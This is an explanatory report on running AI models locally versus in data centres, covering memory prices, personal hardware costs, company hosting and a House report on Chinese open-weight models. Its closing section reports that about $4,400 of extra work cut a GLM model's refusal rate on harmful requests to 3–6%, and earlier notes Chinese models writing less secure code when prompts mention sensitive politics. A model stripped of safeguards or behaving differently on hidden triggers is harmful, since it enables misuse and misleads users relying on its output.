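Smaller models could make up for higher memory prices. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered more than twice as many requests as the best small model of 2023 and needed about a sixth of the memory. Even after a fourfold rise in memory prices, a buyer satisfied with 2023-quality answers can get them for less than before. But people compare local models with what data centres offer today, and the local models that come closest are still large.

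Supporters of local AI can also point out that a laptop has many other uses, so its whole price should not count as a cost of AI. For someone who needs a new laptop anyway, the added cost is only the extra memory. Going from 16 to 32 gigabytes adds about $240 at average prices, up from about $65 a year earlier, and laptop makers usually charge more than the chips cost them. This argument is strong for laptops but weak for a DGX Spark, which few people would buy for anything but AI.

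Shops briefly continued to sell memory at old prices. IDC advised people to buy before the end of 2026, when some holiday deals offered laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory for under $500. At September's contract price for DDR5 chips, that memory alone would have cost the manufacturer $384.

### Who gains and who is left out

Memory makers gained most from the shortage. TechRadar reports that Samsung made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, even though its mobile and network division lost money. IDC also expects Apple to do better than its competitors in 2027, with iPhone shipments falling 2.8% and Android shipments falling 15.8%, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Android phones make up about nine-tenths of the expected drop in units that year.

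Almost all of the decline is in cheap phones. Excluding phones under $200, IDC's totals rise slightly, from about 734 million in 2025 to 773 million in 2027. Some of the phones in the 2027 figure will be the same cheap phones at higher prices, perhaps with less memory. Even so, the supply of phones that can run an AI model may fall much less than the total supply, because few of the lost phones could have run one.

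Local AI was never an option for people who would have bought phones under $100, and the shortage may now leave them without access to AI in data centres too. A data-centre chatbot works on almost any phone with a browser, but the user still needs a phone. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and Popal and Jeronimo called that segment "permanently uneconomical". In the second quarter of 2026, its shipments were almost 60% lower than a year earlier.

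The effect differs by region. In May, IDC (2026) forecast that 2026 phone shipments would fall 23% in the Middle East and Africa but only 6.3% in North America, where 60% of phones cost more than $800. Phones under $150 make up nearly 60% of sales in Africa and about 30% in India. IDC expects many buyers there to keep old phones longer or buy used ones, and some to go back to phones without apps.

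Lower demand from AI companies might not make devices cheap again quickly. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that IDC does not expect PC sales to rebound even if demand for AI falls. An older phone and a free chatbot remain the cheapest way to use AI, so the people with the least money depend on services that ration free users first when compute is scarce.

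## What people who run their own models still depend on

Some people have moved most of their AI use to machines they own, and several have published what it cost and what they still send to a data centre. Businesses have mostly run open-weight models on rented servers instead.

### A journalist's two mini PCs

In mid-March 2026 Stokel-Walker, a technology journalist, bought a mini PC with an AMD chip and 96 gigabytes of memory for about $2,000. He uses it to find story ideas. The system collects articles from news feeds, and a model grades them against a profile of his interests built from nearly 2,000 of his own stories. For the promising ones, other copies of the model research the subject on the web and draft pitches. Further copies act as editors, and the system sends him the surviving ideas on Telegram. He compares their quality to a new graduate's work.

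Most of the models are versions of Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters. The machine could hold much larger ones, but he runs several processes in parallel and needs them to keep up with the news. Together they process 20 to 50 million tokens a day. The average Meta employee used about 24 million, according to the figures in Epoch AI's demand estimate.

The PC reads about 300 tokens per second and writes 5 to 10. His prompts have 7,000 to 18,000 tokens, so a model may need up to a minute before it writes its first word. That would be hopeless for chat, but this system works in the background and nobody is waiting for it. (At 300 tokens per second a machine reads 26 million tokens in a day, so the higher totals are possible only if that is the speed of one process among several.)

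He later hurried to buy a second PC, with 128 gigabytes, before memory prices rose again. The new machine runs models with 27 and 36 billion parameters and brought his daily total to between 50 and 80 million tokens.

At least two-thirds of the tokens he uses now come from his own machines. Most of the rest go to programming. For that, he kept his subscriptions to ChatGPT, which includes Codex, and to a coding plan for GLM, a Chinese model. He tried to run a coding agent on the second PC, but one model was too far behind the paid services and larger ones got stuck in their reasoning. He also needed the paid models to set up the first PC, and he still uses them to repair the system because he stopped learning to program as a teenager. If he lost access to them, his news system would keep running until something broke.

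### When a machine pays for itself

Stokel-Walker estimates that two months of the same work would have cost about $1,500 through the API of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model he considers comparable. At that rate, about $25 a day, the first PC would pay for itself in 80 days. Electricity makes little difference, since a machine that draws 100 watts day and night costs $18 a month to run at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour.

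The choice of comparison matters far more. Before March he paid about $23 a month for two subscriptions, and he still has them, so his spending went up. He saved money only compared with what a new project would have cost in the cloud. He could also have rented a smaller model, such as Qwen3-8B, a slightly older relative of the one he mostly uses. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list its output price as 13.8 cents per million tokens. Even if every token had cost that much, his first PC would have saved him only $2.76 to $6.90 a day.

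Other owners report very different results. In *I replaced $20/day in cloud API costs by running OpenClaw and Hermes*, the blogger rumjahn describes moving agents from paid APIs to a $1,699 mini PC. *Local AI Hardware*, an online post, calculates the savings from a $3,299 machine that generates 120 tokens per second for several simultaneous requests. In *The Real Cost of Using AI in 2026*, adlrocha, a light user, compares a €2,900 machine with a small yearly API bill.

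| Use | Price of machine | API cost avoided | Time to recover the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| News system, compared with GPT-5.4-mini | $2,000 | $25 a day | 80 days |
| News system, compared with a rented small Qwen model | $2,000 | $2.76–$6.90 a day | 10 months to 2 years |
| Agents, if the PC replaces the whole bill | $1,699 | $10–$20 a day | 3 to 6 months |
| Machine that is always busy | $3,299 | about $1,280 a year | 2.6 years |
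| The same machine, busy 10% of the time | $3,299 | about $128 a year | 25 years |
| Light use, about 90 hours a month | €2,900 | a few hundred euros a year at most | decades |

Buying a machine to run models saves money only if the machine is busy for most of the day. Whitehouse repeats a rule of thumb that local hardware often pays off above roughly 5 million tokens a day. Someone who sends 30 chat requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, uses 45,000 tokens, less than 1% of that threshold. Saving money is therefore no reason to buy a machine for ordinary chat, although it may be a reason to use one they already own.

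### How many people run models themselves

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who run local models. Warden, who develops on-device speech models, told Lorica that one reason is that a local model doesn't contact its maker's service, so the maker can't tell that anyone is using it. He also thinks most people have never heard of local models. He blames this more on a lack of marketing than on the software, which he finds easier to use than people expect.

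The available figures measure downloads and data-centre use, not how many people run models on their own devices. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But a downloaded model can end up on a laptop, on a thousand servers or nowhere, and a share of downloads doesn't give the number of users. Five Chinese open-weight models led OpenRouter's weekly token count in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), but data centres generated all of those tokens.

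Fortune (2026) reports spending data from Ramp, a business payments company. Among Ramp customers that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. These firms also rent their computing. A company that downloaded a free model onto its staff's laptops would not appear in the data.

The remaining evidence is individual reports, and the people who write them are unusual. In *Do you own local AI hardware?*, a technology forum thread about whether such hardware had been worth it, jgarr listed two DGX Sparks, two graphics cards and an AI workstation from another manufacturer. People who bought a machine and stopped using it are less likely to reply. Cases like jgarr's and Stokel-Walker's show that a patient user with a large background task can do most of it at home, but not how many people have such a task. Even Stokel-Walker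 couldn't do his programming locally.

### Why companies choose servers

Whitehouse disagrees with people who conclude from small experiments that a whole organisation could run its AI locally. By her account, consumer hardware generates tokens 4 to 10 times more slowly than cloud services, and when local models use other software, they often produce malformed commands that someone has to correct by hand. Employees who are used to Claude or ChatGPT will also notice that the answers are worse.

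She gives no measurements, but Stokel-Walker's failed coding tests support her claim about agents. Token volume is a weaker objection, since one mini PC handled about as many tokens as an average Meta employee used. But a company would need hundreds of these PCs. Equipping 1,000 employees would cost $2 million, and each machine would serve one person, slowly, with a 9-billion-parameter model.

Whitehouse accepts that a shared server can run a better model and batch everyone's requests. She writes that, at high volume, paying a cloud provider per token costs considerably more than self-hosting an open model on rented or owned chips. She rejects "locally hosted models" in her title, but in the article she recommends them for organisations with strict privacy rules, large and predictable workloads or no reliable connection. Her disagreement with supporters of local AI is therefore partly about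 whether "local" means a laptop or a company server.

Company records support this. Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months examining how three American firms used Chinese open-weight models, and their chairmen published the results on 20 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support on US-based providers' servers. One model handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, defining significant use as at least $5,000 in computing costs.

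None of this is on-device inference. Airbnb does not depend on Alibaba to answer its customers' questions, but it still needs someone's data centre. It can, however, move its customised models to a different data centre, which a customer of Claude or GPT cannot do without the developer's consent.

### What a downloaded model protects against

A model on a personal device keeps working when a provider has an outage, tightens a quota, closes an account or changes its rules, as Anthropic did for OpenClaw users. It also protects its owner from sudden price rises. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* describes one that affected GitHub Copilot subscribers who stayed on the old billing system after 1 June. Each request to Claude Opus went from using three requests of their allowance to using 27. Each request to GPT-5.4 mini went from using a third of a request to using six, an 18-fold increase.

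The owner still needs software to run the model. Stokel-Walker uses LM Studio, a program whose source code is not public, so its maker could start charging for it or stop updating it. The same article calls this trading a cloud vendor for a desktop vendor. The warning is a good one, but losing LM Studio would be a smaller problem than losing access to a cloud service, because other programs, including the open-source llama.cpp, can run many of the same models.

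A downloaded model also stays as it was when its training ended. It can look things up if the owner connects it to a search tool, but its own knowledge gets older and its abilities fall behind those of new models. Owners can adapt it, and some of the models on Stokel-Walker's PCs are versions of Qwen that independent developers had retrained. One of them was trained on answers from GLM-5.1, as its name indicates. Retraining extends the life of an existing model, but building a new one from scratch takes far more computing power than these developers have.

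People who run their own models also still depend on hardware. The new PCs Ackerman describes contain chips from Nvidia or AMD, and the main alternative is a Mac with Apple's own chips. But PC owners are exposed to the chip and memory market only when they buy a machine, once every few years, while cloud customers are exposed to it every month.

### Who decides whether there will be a better model

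In November, the Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, also in November, another Chinese company, Alibaba, released Qwen4-Max but kept its parameters private (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

Alibaba had published the parameters of only one Max model before it closed the next one, Qwen4-Max. The open model was Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, according to the Korean forum article *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Qwen4-Max is available only through Alibaba's own services, where it is cheaper than its predecessor, with input tokens costing 25% less.

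Neither Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, nor the slightly larger Kimi K3.1 Pro would run on a laptop. The smaller Qwen4 models, which Alibaba has said it will publish, matter more to device owners. Stokel-Walker's system and the local programming that Migdał recommends both use small Qwen models. If Alibaba changed its mind, device owners could keep using their current models and look to Google, OpenAI, IBM or Thinking Machines Lab for the next one. Those companies, too, publish models because it currently suits them.

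Governments can also restrict access to models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. They also note that newer licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Such a licence could affect a company of Airbnb's size but would hardly affect someone running a model on a laptop.

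The owner has even less choice with a model that comes built into a device. Google decides which version of Gemini Nano goes into Chrome and onto supported phones, and Apple and Microsoft do the same for the models in their operating systems. These models are the easiest way for most people to use on-device AI, since there is nothing to install. They need no subscription and don't depend on the provider's data-centre capacity. But the company can still change what the model will do in an update or reserve the next version for newer devices, and the owner usually can't copy the model to another machine.

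### The House report on Chinese models

The chairmen, both Republicans, found that American firms choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They worry that Chinese developers can use state support to sell at a loss until foreign companies depend on them, and then change the terms. They compare the models with Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove.

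Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main proposals among the report's 12 recommendations:

- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Set a standard for tracing where a model came from, and require a list of the AI components in a product.
- Test Chinese models systematically.
- Build up American open-weight models.

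None of these would stop a private person from running Qwen on a laptop, but a related restriction already applies to part of the government. In October the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with them, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The Trump administration is also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports.

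The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. That is much faster than replacing radio equipment on thousands of towers. Airbnb and DoorDash had also never paid a Chinese developer, so no developer could raise their bills or switch off the models they had already downloaded. They depend on China mainly for the next version, and they could use an American or European model instead if one were as good for the price.

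The chairmen have better evidence for their claim that the models are hard to trace. Anysphere, the third company they investigated, built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The public learned of this only after an independent developer recognised the original. A company that buys software may therefore be using a Chinese model without knowing it. This matters if the model has hidden faults, which running it on a laptop would not fix. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

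The case for using these models is largely practical. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Fortune adds that companies can fine-tune open models more freely and be more confident that nobody will use their data to train a competing product. In a letter to DoorDash quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen themselves acknowledged many of these advantages. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues against both banning the models and ignoring the security risks.

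A broad ban would hurt on-device AI because so many of the good small models are Chinese. American alternatives include Nvidia's Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Thinking Machines' Inkling, but the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. A contractor that had to give up Qwen might well go back to a closed American model in a data centre, with the quotas and prices it had wanted to avoid.

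### Competing hosts and public computing centres

Someone who mainly wants to avoid depending on a single company doesn't need to own the hardware. Any business with enough chips can host Kimi K3.1 Pro for customers, subject to the model's licence. Users can switch hosts if one raises its prices or runs short of capacity. The table shows who controls each of the five things a user depends on.

| | Closed model from its developer | Open model from competing hosts | Open model on a company's own servers | Open model on a laptop |
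|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Developer | Several hosts | Company | Owner |
| Price of use | Developer | Hosts, in competition | Company, through its own costs | Owner, through the device and electricity |
| Permission | Developer | Each host, within the licence | Company, within the licence | Owner, within the licence |
| New models | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Finding chips and memory | Developer and its suppliers | Hosts | Company | Owner |

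Competing hosts have a large advantage over personal devices because they can run the strongest open models and batch requests. A laptop can run only a model perhaps a hundredth of the size. Having several hosts also spreads risk. When Alibaba's own service delivered Qwen3.5 at 6 tokens per second, a customer could look for a faster host.

Switching hosts will not help much if H100s sell out everywhere, as they did in February 2026, because all hosts rent or buy chips in the same market. TechNode reports that Huawei has prepared its own AI chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hosts that can get those chips have some protection against a shortage of Nvidia's. Switching can also be difficult. Whitehouse points out that a company that builds its software around Amazon's AI service also ties itself to Amazon's storage and security systems, and that the large clouds reserve capacity and the newest models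 for their best-paying customers.

Providers could also be publicly funded. The European Union plans to help fund AI gigafactories, very large computing centres meant to give European developers an alternative to American companies. An ordinary user of such a centre would still depend on a central provider with limited capacity and its own rules about who gets access. The centre might favour universities or small firms that commercial providers serve last. It would also take years to build and would compete with other buyers for chips and memory.

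Public centres could do more for device owners by training models than by answering their requests. Serving a model takes computing power for as long as people use it, while a published model can run on millions of devices without further help from the centre that trained it. The Jerusalem Post reports that the House chairmen made a similar proposal in the United States, asking President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources. This is the only response to scarcity discussed here that would make users less dependent on a few companies' willingness to publish new models.

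### Misuse and recalls

A provider that runs a model in its own data centre can watch for abuse, close accounts and add new safeguards for all users at once. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy, and other people can remove the safeguards the model came with. In an example from Bot Mutiny, the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM, at first refused roughly 95% of harmful requests. About $4,400 of additional work reduced that to between 3% and 6%.

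Developers of open models therefore have to deal with misuse before they publish. Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model is far too big for a laptop, so most people who wanted to abuse it would have to rent servers, whose owners might notice. Nobody would notice the same abuse on a personal device, but the models that fit on one are weaker.

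Faults are harder to correct in models that people run themselves. If a provider finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice, it can replace the model the same day. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but each owner has to hear about it and install it, and adapted copies under other names may never get the correction. Owners do have an advantage when the new version is the faulty one, because they can keep the old one.
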